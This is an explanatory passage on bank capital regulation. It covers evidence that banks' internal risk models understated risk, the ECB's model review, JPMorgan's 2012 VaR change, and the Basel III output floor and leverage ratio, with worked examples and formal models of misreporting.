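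The Basel Committee meant banks to gain from adopting the IRB approach, so a fall in risk weights after approval is not in itself a sign of manipulation. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that modelling choices and better measurement cannot explain the whole fall. They also report that it was particularly large at weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain. Better measurement alone would not produce that difference unless weak banks happened to hold more loans for which the old rules had required too much capital.

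Standardised loans at the 45 German banks had an average risk weight of 61.6%. Applying the IRB formula to those loans, with the banks' PDs, gives 59%, so the change of formula explains only a small reduction. IRB loans averaged 49%. At least for company loans in Germany, most of the difference therefore came from the borrowers or the estimates, and the comparison of PDs for the same firm suggests that the estimates played a part.

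Mariathasan and Merrouche, in *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, examined whether approval made risk weights less informative. After banks adopted their own models, the ratio of RWA to assets was worse at distinguishing banks that authorities had to resolve between 2007 and 2010 from those they did not. This is weaker evidence about motive than the link with low capital, because models can fail to identify risky banks in a crisis for many reasons.

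### Evidence of honest or smaller differences

Other studies, some using very similar data, found more innocent explanations. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks' risk estimates for the same syndicated loans. Their estimates of the probability of default (PD) differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Plosser and Santos, who used several years of data from more banks, found that consistent differences in PD were more widespread.

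Many of the nine banks differed consistently in their estimates of loss given default (LGD). For an identical portfolio, the bank with the highest LGDs would need twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. Firestone and Rezende argue that behaviour that complies with the Basel rules explains at least part of the differences. A bank can comply and still act in its own interest by choosing the permitted method that gives the lower LGD. But Plosser and Santos found no relation between LGD and capital. There is therefore no sign in the US data that the incentive to understate risk affected LGD, the input that made the largest consistent difference to capital requirements.

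Consistent differences between banks explained only 5% of the variation in the German default probabilities that Berg and Koziol studied. This seems to be the hardest finding to reconcile with systematic understatement of risk. Behn and colleagues, whose data cover the same years, nevertheless list Berg and Koziol's paper among those that confirm their own results.

The two findings are compatible. A bank's overall average can hide the difference Behn and colleagues measured between its IRB loans and its standardised loans. A small share of the variation can also have a large effect on capital. If consistent differences between banks account for 5% of the variance, their standard deviation is about 22% of the total standard deviation (the square root of 0.05), and they do not cancel out across a large portfolio as disagreements about particular borrowers do. Berg and Koziol's result is good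 evidence that most disagreement about individual borrowers is not strategic, but weaker evidence about the bias in a bank's total requirement.

Jin and colleagues also treat the differences between US lenders' PDs as genuine disagreement. *Banking on Disagreement* reports that lenders disagree more about larger loans and loans with larger syndicates. This could explain, without deliberate understatement, why estimates differ widely on large loans, where Plosser and Santos found the strongest link with capital, but it does not explain why the low estimates come from banks that are short of capital.

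Banks' models can be informative even if banks have some influence on the results. *Do banks' internal Basel risk estimates reflect risk?* (Barakova and Palvia, 2014) used supervisory data on US banks and found that model-based risk weights were highly correlated with loan performance, while Basel I's fixed weights were not. Capital requirements based on the models were also higher than under Basel I, especially for portfolios recently under stress, such as mortgages.

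These results support the use of models and are evidence against the view that banks invent their estimates. However, as with banks' rankings of common borrowers, a high correlation does not show that the estimates are at the right level. Recent losses may also have forced banks to raise their mortgage estimates, in which case the results are weak evidence of how banks rate loans before losses appear.

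Banks' estimates can be weak even where the capital rules are not directly involved. Kärnä and Östling Svensson's *Predicting Credit Deterioration* examined the PDs that Swedish banks use in their accounts. The PDs matched the overall rate at which firms moved to a higher level of risk but explained little of the variation between individual borrowers. Lending rates provided only limited information, which is a reason for caution about the German and US studies' use of interest rates as evidence of what a bank really believes.

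### Incentives and intent

Banks with low capital tend to report low risk estimates. Studies have found this in German and US loans and in the trading portfolios of large international banks, whether they compared the estimates with other lenders' PDs or with actual trading losses. Honest error could explain this only if banks became more optimistic when they were short of capital, in all of these settings.

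Optimism and low capital could occur together without any motive to understate risk, because an honestly optimistic bank suffers larger losses than it expected, and those losses reduce its capital. Plosser and Santos reply that a bank should learn from its losses and raise its PDs, so low capital would accompany higher PDs, the opposite of what they found. Banks might learn slowly, however, particularly during the financial crisis, which would weaken this reply. Honest optimism is a less convincing explanation for the difference between German loans that counted towards a bank's capital requirement and loans that did not.

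The studies therefore give good evidence that incentives influence some of the estimates banks report. They do not show that anyone at a bank reported a figure they believed to be false. A bank short of capital might ask its analysts to recheck every high PD and accept every low one, or it might choose the more favourable of two reasonable models. Its staff could sincerely defend each decision, and the data would look the same as if a manager had ordered lower figures. Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about outright fraud.

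A pattern across many banks does not show which ones understated risk. A bank with little capital and low estimated probabilities of default may be right about its borrowers. To judge a particular case, a supervisor would need to know which methods the bank considered, who chose among them and what reasons they gave at the time.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. For the median German loan, the comparison within the same firm implies that the capital requirement is somewhat more than a tenth too low, while the calculation from actual defaults implies a much larger shortfall across the portfolio. The main German, US and trading data end in 2012 or 2013, so they cannot show whether later supervision has reduced the bias. They suggest that the bias was strongest at banks with little capital, and therefore that reported capital ratios were least reliable for the banks closest to the minimum.

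## What inspections and one trading loss revealed about model choices

Supervisors who visit a bank can read the files behind an estimate and ask staff why they chose one method over another. Researchers conducting the statistical studies could not do this, so they could rarely tell an honest mistake from one that suited the bank. Inspections and inquiries have traced some low estimates to particular decisions.

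### Choices the rules left open

For its 2013 study of credit risk, the Basel Committee surveyed how banks and supervisors arrived at the inputs to the risk-weight formula. They defined default differently. A borrower normally defaults when a payment is 90 days late, but supervisors could extend this to as much as 180 days for retail borrowers and public bodies, and about half of the jurisdictions did.

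Banks also counted the days differently. If a borrower pays only half of each monthly instalment, a bank that counts the time since the borrower was last up to date records a default after 90 days. A bank that waits until the arrears equal 90 days' payments records it after about 180 days.

A later default date does not necessarily lower the capital requirement. Suppose 20 of a bank's 1,000 equal mortgages fall 90 days behind. Eight of the borrowers catch up at no cost to the bank. The other 12 reach 180 days, and the bank loses 20% of the value of their loans. The table applies the Basel formula for mortgages to this example.

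| | Default at 90 days | Default at 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 20 | 12 |
| PD | 2% | 1.2% |
| LGD | 12% | 20% |
| Risk weight | 23% | 28% |

The bank loses the same amount either way, but the later date raises its requirement by about a fifth because the requirement is more sensitive to LGD than to PD. But if a regulatory minimum already determines the LGD, only the PD changes and the requirement falls.

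The rules deliberately left open what counted as a downturn when banks estimated loss given default (LGD), and banks' definitions varied widely. Some banks in emerging economies struggled to find any relevant downturn in their data.

Banks had at least five years of their own data for estimating PDs on almost every portfolio, but more than ten years on only a quarter of them. Many banks added a margin of caution for poor data or possible errors in the model, sometimes because their supervisors expected it. The size of the margin varied. If two banks both calculate a PD of 1% and add margins of 10% and 50%, they report 1.1% and 1.5%, so the more cautious bank appears to have riskier borrowers.

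Practice differed even for maturity, which banks read from the contract rather than estimate. Suppose a company with a PD of 0.5% has a five-year credit line and draws on it for three months at a time. Some jurisdictions used the date when the line expires, which gives a maturity of five years. Others used the date when the company must repay the current drawing, which gives the usual minimum of one year. The capital requirement is almost twice as large under the first reading. The Committee attributed these differences mainly to supervisors and thought clearer rules could remove them.

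Clearer rules would help less with estimates of how much a company will draw from an unused credit line before it defaults. Using their own models, banks estimated about 50% of the unused amount on average, while the foundation version prescribes 75%. The estimates varied substantially between banks, and many relied on expert judgement because so few large companies default.

### Visits to 12 banks

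The Committee also sent supervisors to 12 of the 32 banks that had rated the same borrowers. The supervisors found that the data sets behind the banks' estimates had almost nothing in common. Two banks had used data that did not cover the global financial crisis, although their home supervisors had already told them to rebuild the models.

Many banks' records of company defaults came mostly from small and medium-sized firms. Some banks could separate these from the defaults of large companies, but others applied the combined data to both. The Committee thought this had probably contributed to the differences in the banks' estimates. A medium-sized firm often borrows from one or two banks against its premises or equipment, while a large company can borrow from many lenders without collateral. The amounts banks recover from medium-sized firms are therefore a poor guide to what they would recover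 from large companies.

Banks could also agree on a borrower's quality and still report different PDs. Many linked their internal grades to credit rating agencies' grades but assigned different default rates to the same agency grade. This helps explain why banks in the 2013 test ranked borrowers consistently but disagreed about the level of risk.

For loans to governments, banks relied heavily on judgement, which produced both higher and lower estimates. If banks used judgement mainly to save capital, most of these estimates should have been low. But the 12 banks visited included some with results well above the benchmark and some well below, so the visits are weak evidence of how often judgement favours the bank.

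### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a much larger review in 2016. Its inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), these investigations covered nearly all the market-risk and counterparty-risk models in use. There were too many credit-risk models to inspect them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst. The chosen models accounted for 66% of the lending in scope. The ECB left out loans to governments, the class in which banks' estimates had differed most in 2013, because it expected the rules for those loans to change.

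Each team worked from the same guide to the rules, requested data in a standard form and ran a common set of checks. Inspectors from other countries then compared the draft reports, so that similar faults would lead to similar findings. This mattered because national supervisors had approved many of the models under different readings of the same rules.

The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings and classed about 30% as severe. The table shows how often each type of model had at least one severe finding.

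| Type of model | Subject of the finding | Share with a severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Retail and smaller firms | PD | 67% of investigations |
| Retail and smaller firms | LGD | 95% of investigations |
| Larger firms, banks and specialised lending | PD and LGD | 96% of investigations |
| Market risk | VaR and stressed VaR methods | About 60% of investigations |
| Market risk | Incremental risk charge | Just over 80% of banks with such a model |

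These figures do not measure misconduct. Some findings arose because the rules had been unclear or because a bank had followed its national supervisor's earlier interpretation. Others arose because inspectors judged banks against draft standards that were not yet binding.

Some of the recurring faults were errors in basic arithmetic. In one of the ECB's invented examples, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its annual default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The rules require the average of the seven annual rates, which is 3.1%. Several banks had instead divided all their defaults by all their borrowers, which gives 2.7% here because the recent years, with more borrowers and lower default rates, count for more. An analyst could easily make this mistake in good faith.

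The next table compares this fault with two others that the ECB illustrates. The figures in the last column come from the Basel formula. In the first two rows, they are for a company loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

| Practice | Estimate with the ECB's preferred method | Estimate with the bank's method | Change in capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling all years' defaults | PD of 3.1% | PD of 2.7% | −3% |
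| Using data from 2013–17 only, not 2005–17 | PD of 1.6% | PD of 0.8% | −21% |
| Discounting later recoveries at 2%, not 5.5% | LGD of 69.5% | LGD of 66.7% | −4% |

The discount rate matters more when a bank recovers most of a loan, but slowly. If it gets back 80 of every 100 after four years, the LGD is 35% at the higher rate and 26% at the lower one, so using the lower rate reduces the requirement by about a quarter.

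In every investigation of retail LGD models, inspectors found faults in how banks calculated past losses. In 42% of these investigations, they also found severe weaknesses in how the models separated riskier loans from safer ones. Some banks had so few relevant losses among larger borrowers that they had not derived their LGDs for these borrowers from actual losses or representative data.

### The €275 billion increase

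The ECB estimated that its decisions would add about €275 billion to RWA, or 12% of the RWA that the inspected models produced. Banks' ratios of common equity, the highest-quality capital, to RWA would fall by 0.71 percentage points on average and by 0.51 at the median bank. For a bank with a ratio of 15%, a fall of 0.71 points is equivalent to its total RWA rising by about 5%. The median investigation raised the RWA it covered by 10%, but the average increase was 26%, so a few models must have needed very large corrections.

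Part of the increase reflected uncertainty about the models, although an ECB press release (2021) attributed it to the discovery that banks held more risk than they had estimated. When inspectors doubted an LGD model but could not measure its error, the ECB often set a floor at the values in the foundation version, such as 45% for unsecured loans. Such a floor covers uncertainty as well as known understatement, and it may exceed the true risk.

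Corrections that only raise low estimates increase the total even when errors are random. Suppose the right requirement is 100, and half of the banks report 90 while the other half report 110. The average is correct, but if a supervisor raises the low figures to 100 and leaves the high ones alone, the average rises to 105. Most of the ECB's immediate corrections addressed understatement, so the increase in RWA does not measure how much of the error banks introduced to hold less capital.

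The total also includes model changes that banks had requested. It leaves out some effects of the review, because some banks improved their models before the inspectors arrived, withdrew requests for new ones or returned to simpler approaches. The ECB also expected further changes as banks replaced the temporary corrections with better models.

### JPMorgan's change of model in 2012

JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. A US Senate subcommittee published a report on the loss in March 2013, after the bank completed its own investigation.

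In January 2012, the office was exceeding its VaR limit. At the end of the month it adopted a new model, which the bank's own reviewers had approved, and the office's VaR fell by about half. This brought the office back within its limit without reducing its positions, and the traders kept adding to them. On 10 May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, which then grew, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investor site's summary of the Senate report, says the bank dropped the new model in May.

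A better model would have shown that the office was still above its VaR limit, which should have led managers to question the positions. It would not have predicted a loss of $6.2 billion, because VaR estimates losses over a short period and these built up over months.

Part of the fall in VaR came from a spreadsheet error. The bank's own investigation found that the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the analyst had meant to divide by their average. This halved every measured change. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended calculation gives 10/105, or 9.5%, and the faulty one gives 10/210, or 4.8%. According to Forensic Legibility, an anonymous site and so a weak source, people still dispute whether the error was accidental.

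There is better evidence that staff wanted a lower figure. The Senate report, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), says that traders, risk staff and analysts often attacked the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the reported risk. The blog calls the new model part of a cover-up. But the quoted passage also says analysts had concluded that the old model was too conservative, and they may have believed this.

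The office was also trying to reduce its RWA. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes efforts to reduce capital as central to the case. CRM is the comprehensive risk measure, the model for correlation trading.

The error and the pressure probably reinforced each other. The error halved the VaR, which gave the traders what they wanted. If it had doubled the VaR, the office would have been even further above its limit, and someone would probably have looked for a mistake at once. Pressure can therefore determine which unintentional errors survive.

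Oversight was a separate failure. According to the Senate report, routine reports showed managers that the office had breached its risk limits, but they mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. JPMorgan Chase conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that scrutiny of the office had not kept pace with its portfolio's growing complexity. The Senate subcommittee also criticised the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main supervisor, for failing to question the new model and the breaches. The agency later told the subcommittee that the trades had been unsafe and unsound, but it reached this view after the losses had become public.

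Investors had even less information. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* describes concerns that the change in how the bank reported VaR had hidden the risks. Anyone who compared a VaR from the old model with one from the new model would have concluded that the office was taking less risk.

JPMorgan kept changing the model after the loss. Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss* reproduces a press report that the bank used at least four models for the portfolio between January 2012 and early 2013. One revision in 2012 cut the whole bank's VaR by 20%, while the change in 2013 had little effect. Banks have good reasons to revise models, and a lower result does not prove that a model is worse. But outsiders who see only the result cannot judge which revisions were sound.

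### The limits of reviewing models one by one

Unlike comparisons between banks, inspection can find the cause of an unusual figure. A bank with a low LGD may have made an error in discounting, or it may be good at recovering money. An inspector can correct the error without penalising a bank that recovers money well.

The ECB could also make supervisors more consistent. It introduced a common method for setting VaR multipliers, which gives higher multipliers to banks with more, and more severe, uncorrected faults. The multiplier rose for about half of the 30 banks concerned and stayed the same or fell for the rest. Differences between supervisors had caused part of the variation in the Basel Committee's first trading test, and banks cannot remove those differences by improving their models.

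But inspection is slow and expensive. An investigation took about 30 weeks on average, including 14 at the bank, so teams spent roughly 2,800 weeks on site across the 200 investigations. The ECB had too few inspectors for its ordinary model approvals even before the review began. It moved staff from other inspections and hired consultants, whose firms had to keep their teams separate from other work and wait before taking on related assignments.

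Models also change after inspectors leave. The review created more work, because banks had to submit revised models for approval while adapting to new EU rules. The ECB gave banks 12 to 18 months to act on more than 40% of its binding requests, and longer on about a third. For later supervision, the ECB planned to set stricter priorities, carry out fewer and lighter inspections, and encourage banks to use fewer models. In 2025, some EU banks' models still did not meet the new rules.

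The ECB concluded that consistent supervision of internal models was possible, and that the models' reliability should not be in doubt once banks had corrected the faults. Its evidence for the models' reliability is thin. To calculate the effect on variation, the ECB mainly simulated how its corrections would change banks' LGDs for large companies and financial institutions. The estimates moved closer together, mainly because the ECB had imposed the rulebook's value on many of them. This shows that a common floor narrows differences, but it is little evidence that banks' own models had converged.

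Arnal and Lannoo argue that material variation remained after the review, and that supervisors therefore need a limit on banks' total RWA as well as inspections of individual models. The EBA still found a wide range of LGDs at the end of 2024, which gives their argument some support, although part of that range may reflect real differences in collateral and recoveries.

Some variation would remain even if every bank complied with the rules. The ECB could order a bank to change its practice where the rules prescribed a method, such as how to calculate a default rate. When the rules left the method open, the ECB more often asked the bank to document and justify its choice. If two banks justify different choices equally well, an inspector has no grounds for making either change.

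The ECB also had legal power over all 65 banks. The Basel Committee has no such power over banks or their supervisors, so it could not run a similar review across its members and enforce the results.

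## The output floor and other limits on internal models

The output floor limits how far internal models can lower a bank's capital requirement. A bank's RWA may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches give. The Basel Committee can agree on such a rule even though it cannot inspect banks' models in every member country. Its oversight body, made up of central bank governors and heads of supervision, approved the floor in December 2017.

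The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), the text of the agreement, notes that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the peak of the financial crisis. *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Committee's short guide to the reforms, explains that it no longer wanted to rely on models alone because banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when their models set the requirement, and because nobody can reliably model some assets, such as loans to borrowers that rarely default. The recitals of the EU law that adopted the floor, reproduced on the legislation site EU Monitor, state more directly that models tend to underestimate risk.

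The floor applies even if a supervisor has not proved that a bank understated its risk. A bank whose internal model gives a figure below the floor must use the floor instead, whether it made an honest mistake, chose a favourable method or holds safer loans.

### The rule and the Basel Committee's example

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets out the rule, which in symbols is:

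RWA = max(RWA from the bank's approved approaches, 72.5% × RWA from the standardised approaches)

The approved approaches are a bank's normal mix of models for some exposures and rulebook weights for others. The table shows the Committee's example, with the last column calculated for each row.

| | Bank's approved approaches | Standardised approaches | 72.5% of standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, class A | 45 | 80 | 58 |
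| Loans, class B | 5 | 32 | 23.2 |
| Loans, class C (no model) | 12 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Operational risk (no model) | 12 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Total RWA | 76 | 140 | 101.5 |

The bank must use 101.5 because it is higher than 76. As Arnal and Lannoo calculate, the capital needed to meet an 8% requirement then rises from 6.08 to 8.12, still well below the 11.2 that the standardised approaches would require. If the bank has capital of 10, its reported ratio falls from 13.2% to 9.9%, even though its loans and capital have not changed.

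The floor applies only to the total, so a bank may still report a very low figure for one kind of loan. In the example, the modelled figure for class B is less than a sixth of the standardised one. A separate floor of 72.5% on every row would give total RWA of 108.1 instead of 101.5. The modelled rows as a group can also fall below 72.5% of their standardised figure, because the unmodelled rows count in full towards the bank's total. The unmodelled rows contribute 24, so the modelled rows could total as little as 77.5, or 67% of their standardised figure, before the floor applied.

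The same rule reduces how much the invented bank at the start can lend. The floor raises its RWA from 80 to about 109, which is 72.5% of the 150 under the rulebook's weights. The bank can then add about 109 in company loans before its capital ratio falls to the 8% minimum, instead of the 179 that its own weights allowed.

The Committee bars banks from using the IRB approach or their market-risk models anywhere in the standardised calculation, even through a cross-reference from another rule. This avoids the weakness of the 2013 floor for correlation trading, which depended on banks' own estimates. An older general floor had failed because the Committee based it on Basel I, which many banks and countries no longer applied, and because countries interpreted the floor differently.

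### What the floor leaves alone

Suppose three banks hold identical loans with standardised RWA of 100, and their models give 50, 75 and 95. The floor raises the lowest figure to 72.5 and does not change the other two. At 8%, the capital requirements are 5.8, 6.0 and 7.6. The highest is about 1.3 times the lowest, down from 1.9, but the bank whose model gives 95 still needs about a quarter more capital than the one whose model gives 75.

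A bank can therefore report up to 27.5% less than the standardised figure without triggering the floor, and it has a reason to lower its estimates until it reaches that point. In the example, the bank at 95 could reduce its required capital by 1.8 by reporting 72.5 instead, while the bank at 50 would gain nothing from a lower estimate.

Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018), which criticises the output floor, applies it to figures from the Basel Committee's 2016 study. Banks' average risk weights for large companies ranged from 25% to 61%. If the standardised weight were 61%, the floor would be 72.5% of that, or 44%, just below the median of 46.5%. The highest weight would then be about 1.4 times the lowest instead of 2.4 times. But the banks had lent to different companies, so the floor would remove some variation caused by differences in risk as well as variation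 caused by differences in banks' practices.

### Limits on inputs and on the use of models

The 2017 agreement also restricted the models themselves. The table shows the main changes.

| Exposure | Methods allowed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, other financial institutions, and companies in groups with revenue above €500 million | Standardised or foundation IRB | Advanced IRB removed |
| Other companies | Standardised, foundation or advanced IRB | None |
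| Retail loans | Standardised or advanced IRB | None |
| Shares | Standardised | All IRB versions removed |
| Operational risk | One standardised method | All models removed |

Without the advanced version, banks can no longer use their own estimates of loss given default (LGD) for these borrowers. In the Committee's 2013 test, giving every bank the same LGD narrowed the spread in risk weights more than giving them the same probability of default (PD). But much of the spread remained even with equal LGDs, and the new rules still let banks estimate these borrowers' PDs.

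Loans to governments had shown the widest relative differences, yet the agreement left their treatment unchanged, according to *The Basel Committee finalises the Basel III agreements*, a summary by the consultancy Forvis Mazars. These differences have a modest effect on total RWA because governments' risk weights are so low. But the Committee's argument about borrowers that rarely default applies to governments at least as well as to large companies.

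Where banks can still use models, input floors set minimum values for some of the estimates. Forvis Mazars gives the new minimum PD as 0.05%, up from 0.03%. For a company loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the Basel formula gives a risk weight of about 14% at the old minimum and about 20% at the new one. A bank that rates its best borrowers at the minimum therefore needs over a third more capital for them. An input floor raises any estimate below it, even at a bank whose total RWA is far above the output floor, but it doesn't correct a PD estimate of 1% for a borrower whose true PD is 2%.

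The Committee stopped allowing banks to use internal models for operational risk. Fines for misconduct had been among the largest losses since the crisis, and the Committee considered such losses hard to predict with internal models. The formula that replaced them multiplies a measure based on the bank's income by a factor that reflects its own losses over ten years. A bank can lower the result by having fewer losses, but not by choosing a different model.

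Countries may go further. The Committee treats a country that allows only the standardised approaches as fully compliant with the Basel rules.

### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, including some that do not appear on its balance sheet, such as commitments to lend. It does not use risk weights, so no change in a bank's PDs or LGDs can alter the requirement.

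A hypothetical bank holds mortgages worth 1,000. Its model gives them an average risk weight of 15%, and the standardised weight is 30%. The minimum for Tier 1 capital is 6% of RWA.

| Rule | Calculation | Tier 1 capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6% × 150 | 9 |
| Output floor | 6% × 72.5% × 300 | 13 |
| Leverage ratio | 3% × 1,000 | 30 |

The leverage ratio is the strictest rule for this bank. If the bank halved its risk weight, the first requirement would fall to 4.5 and the other two would stay the same. For a bank with an average risk weight of 70%, the risk-based requirement would be 42, so the leverage ratio would have no effect.

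With these two minimums, the leverage ratio is stricter for any bank whose average risk weight is below 50%. Banks must also hold buffers above the minimums, and these buffers change the threshold. The 2017 agreement required the largest international banks to hold a leverage buffer equal to half their extra risk-based buffer, so a bank with an extra risk-based buffer of 2% needs a leverage ratio of 4%. Money and Banking put the threshold for such banks at about 44%, close to the average risk weight of euro-area banks.

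The leverage ratio ignores differences in risk between assets, so it requires the same capital against a government bond as against a loan to a struggling company. When the output floor applies, it also ignores the bank's own estimates, but it still distinguishes between the broad classes of asset in the rulebook. This is why the Basel Committee kept both rules.

### The dispute over the level

The percentage was perhaps the most contentious part of the package, and disagreement over it delayed the agreement by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. The next table shows how much the percentage affects the bank in the Committee's example.

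| Floor | RWA | Requirement at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 (floor has no effect) | 6.08 |
| 60% | 84 | 6.72 |
| 70% | 98 | 7.84 |
| 72.5% | 101.5 | 8.12 |
| 80% | 112 | 8.96 |

A floor below about 54% would not have changed this bank's RWA, and each percentage point above that level adds 1.4. Countries whose banks held many loans with low modelled weights had much more reason to oppose a high floor than countries whose banks already used rulebook weights. The Committee's guide explains why a floor is necessary but gives no calculation for choosing 72.5% over 70% or 75%, so the figure was probably negotiated.

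GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, a commentary on an earlier draft of the credit-risk rules, concluded that the Committee ultimately aimed to abolish internal models. The final agreement kept them for a large part of bank lending. Euromoney judged it less harsh than many had expected, although it could still force banks to raise a great deal of capital.

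To ease the transition, the Committee planned to raise the floor in steps from 50% in 2022 to 72.5% in 2027, though it later postponed these dates. It also let supervisors cap the increase in a bank's RWA at 25% during the transition. With a floor of 70%, that cap would have kept the example bank's RWA at 95 instead of 98.

### Which banks the floor affects

The Basel Committee's monitoring data suggest that the floor will determine RWA at 24% of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021 (Risk.net, *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*). About three-quarters of banks would still calculate their requirements with their usual approaches.

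A bank affected by the floor does not always have to raise capital. If the bank in the Committee's example had capital of 12, its ratio would fall from 15.8% to 11.8%, still above the 8% minimum. Arnal and Lannoo report that the European Banking Authority found full implementation of the reforms would leave EU banks only slightly short of Tier 1 capital in total, even though the floor and the new operational-risk rules were the main causes of the higher requirements. Even when the total shortfall is small, the effect can be large for a few banks that rely heavily on models.

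### Formal models of misreporting

Economists had considered such rules before the Committee adopted the floor. In *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, Blum (2008) analysed a supervisor that bases requirements on the risk each bank reports but has limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks. A limit that does not depend on reported risk may then be necessary to make banks report truthfully.

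Blum gives two reasons why a bank has less incentive to understate its risk if it must hold more capital. First, shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, and any further losses fall on depositors or the state. With more capital in the bank, shareholders bear more of the losses, so they gain less from understating risk. Second, the supervisor can take more from the bank if it catches the bank understating risk.

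A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the limit can change a bank's decision. Bank E is safe and should hold capital of 2 against its loans of 100. Bank F is risky and should hold 8. The supervisor cannot tell them apart. Each unit of capital costs a bank 0.1 a year. The supervisor has a 25% chance of detecting a false report and can fine a bank no more than its capital.

| If Bank F claims to be as safe as Bank E | No leverage limit | Leverage limit of 3% |
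|---|---|---|
| Capital it holds | 2 | 3 |
| Yearly saving | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Largest possible fine | 2 | 3 |
| Expected fine | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Without the limit, Bank F would save more by lying than it would expect to pay in fines. The limit makes the saving smaller than the expected fine, so Bank F reports truthfully and holds 8. The limit also makes Bank E hold 3 instead of 2, although Bank E did nothing wrong.

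The result depends on how likely the supervisor is to discover a false report. With a 50% chance, Bank F would report truthfully even without a limit. With a 5% chance, the limit would have to exceed 5.3% of loans, and Bank E would have to hold over two and a half times as much capital as its risk justified.

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, is more sceptical about floors. In this analysis, a bank knows which risk model is right but may report a more optimistic one, and the regulator has to design rules with this in mind. The best solution there is to penalise a bank when its losses would have been very unlikely under the model it reported. Supervisors already do something similar for trading, where they raise the multiplier of a bank whose losses exceed its VaR too often.

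Penalties work less well when the rival models differ only about extreme losses. By the time these losses show that the bank's model was too optimistic, the bank has failed and cannot pay. Colliard considers two remedies, both of which would be expensive. The state could promise to rescue only banks that had reported cautiously, or it could require every bank to hold enough capital to pay a penalty.

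Colliard finds that requirements should rise less steeply with reported risk if the regulator cannot use penalties at all. This differs from adding a floor, as another invented example shows. In it, three banks should hold capital of 4, 6 and 8.

| | Requirements based fully on risk | With a floor of 5 | Flatter requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest bank | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle bank | 6 | 6 | 6 |
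| Riskiest bank | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Riskiest bank's saving if it claims to be the middle one | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The floor raises the safest bank's requirement without reducing what the riskiest bank gains by moderately understating its risk. The flatter schedule halves this gain but leaves the riskiest bank with too little capital even when it reports honestly. Colliard explains the difference between his conclusions and Blum's by the fact that Blum's paper has only two kinds of bank, in which case a floor and a flatter schedule amount to the same thing.

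Competition between banks can make a floor counterproductive. If a leverage limit makes safe banks lend less, interest rates on loans rise. Riskier banks that the limit does not affect can then earn more from each extra loan, so they have more reason to report optimistic models that let them lend more. Colliard gives the same warning about floors based on the standardised approach.

How much this matters for the 2017 floor depends on how far the affected banks cut their lending. The small shortfall in the EU suggests a limited effect on interest rates there. The theory can be tested. If banks' low estimates are honest mistakes, a new floor should not change the estimates of banks above it, so a fall in those estimates after the floor takes effect, without their borrowers having become safer, would be evidence of strategic reporting.

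Closer monitoring can also lead a bank to produce less information. Leitner and Yilmaz (2016), in *Regulating a Model*, study a bank that can build several models and choose which ones to show its regulator. The bank produces less information when the regulator is more likely to discover the models it wasn't shown, because the regulator could use that information to stop investments the bank wants to make.

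The paper's introductory example has four equally likely situations. The bank can invest 1 in a project that returns 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Creditors bear part of the loss if the project fails, so shareholders value the project differently from society as a whole.

| Situation | Chance of success | Net value to society | Net value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.8 | −0.17 |
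| 2 | 40% | −0.2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A precise model identifies the situation exactly, while a vague one shows only whether it is situation 1. If the regulator sees everything, a bank with the precise model may invest only in situation 4, and its shareholders gain 0.15 on average. With the vague model, the regulator allows the project whenever situation 1 is ruled out, because the average value of the other three is positive. Shareholders then gain 0.185 on average, so the bank chooses the vague model.

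If the regulator instead saw only the vague model and the bank kept the precise one private, the bank would invest in situations 2 and 4 and avoid situation 3, where both society and shareholders lose. The average value to society would be 0.10, compared with 0.05 under full monitoring, so the regulator does better by not seeing the precise model.

Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is still best when the bank gains so much from good information that it would produce it anyway, or so little that only very light monitoring would persuade it to. Large banks need risk estimates to price loans and manage their business, which suggests that many are in the first position. But the result does show why it helps that a regulator can apply a floor without seeing the models a bank keeps for its own decisions.

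### Objections to floors

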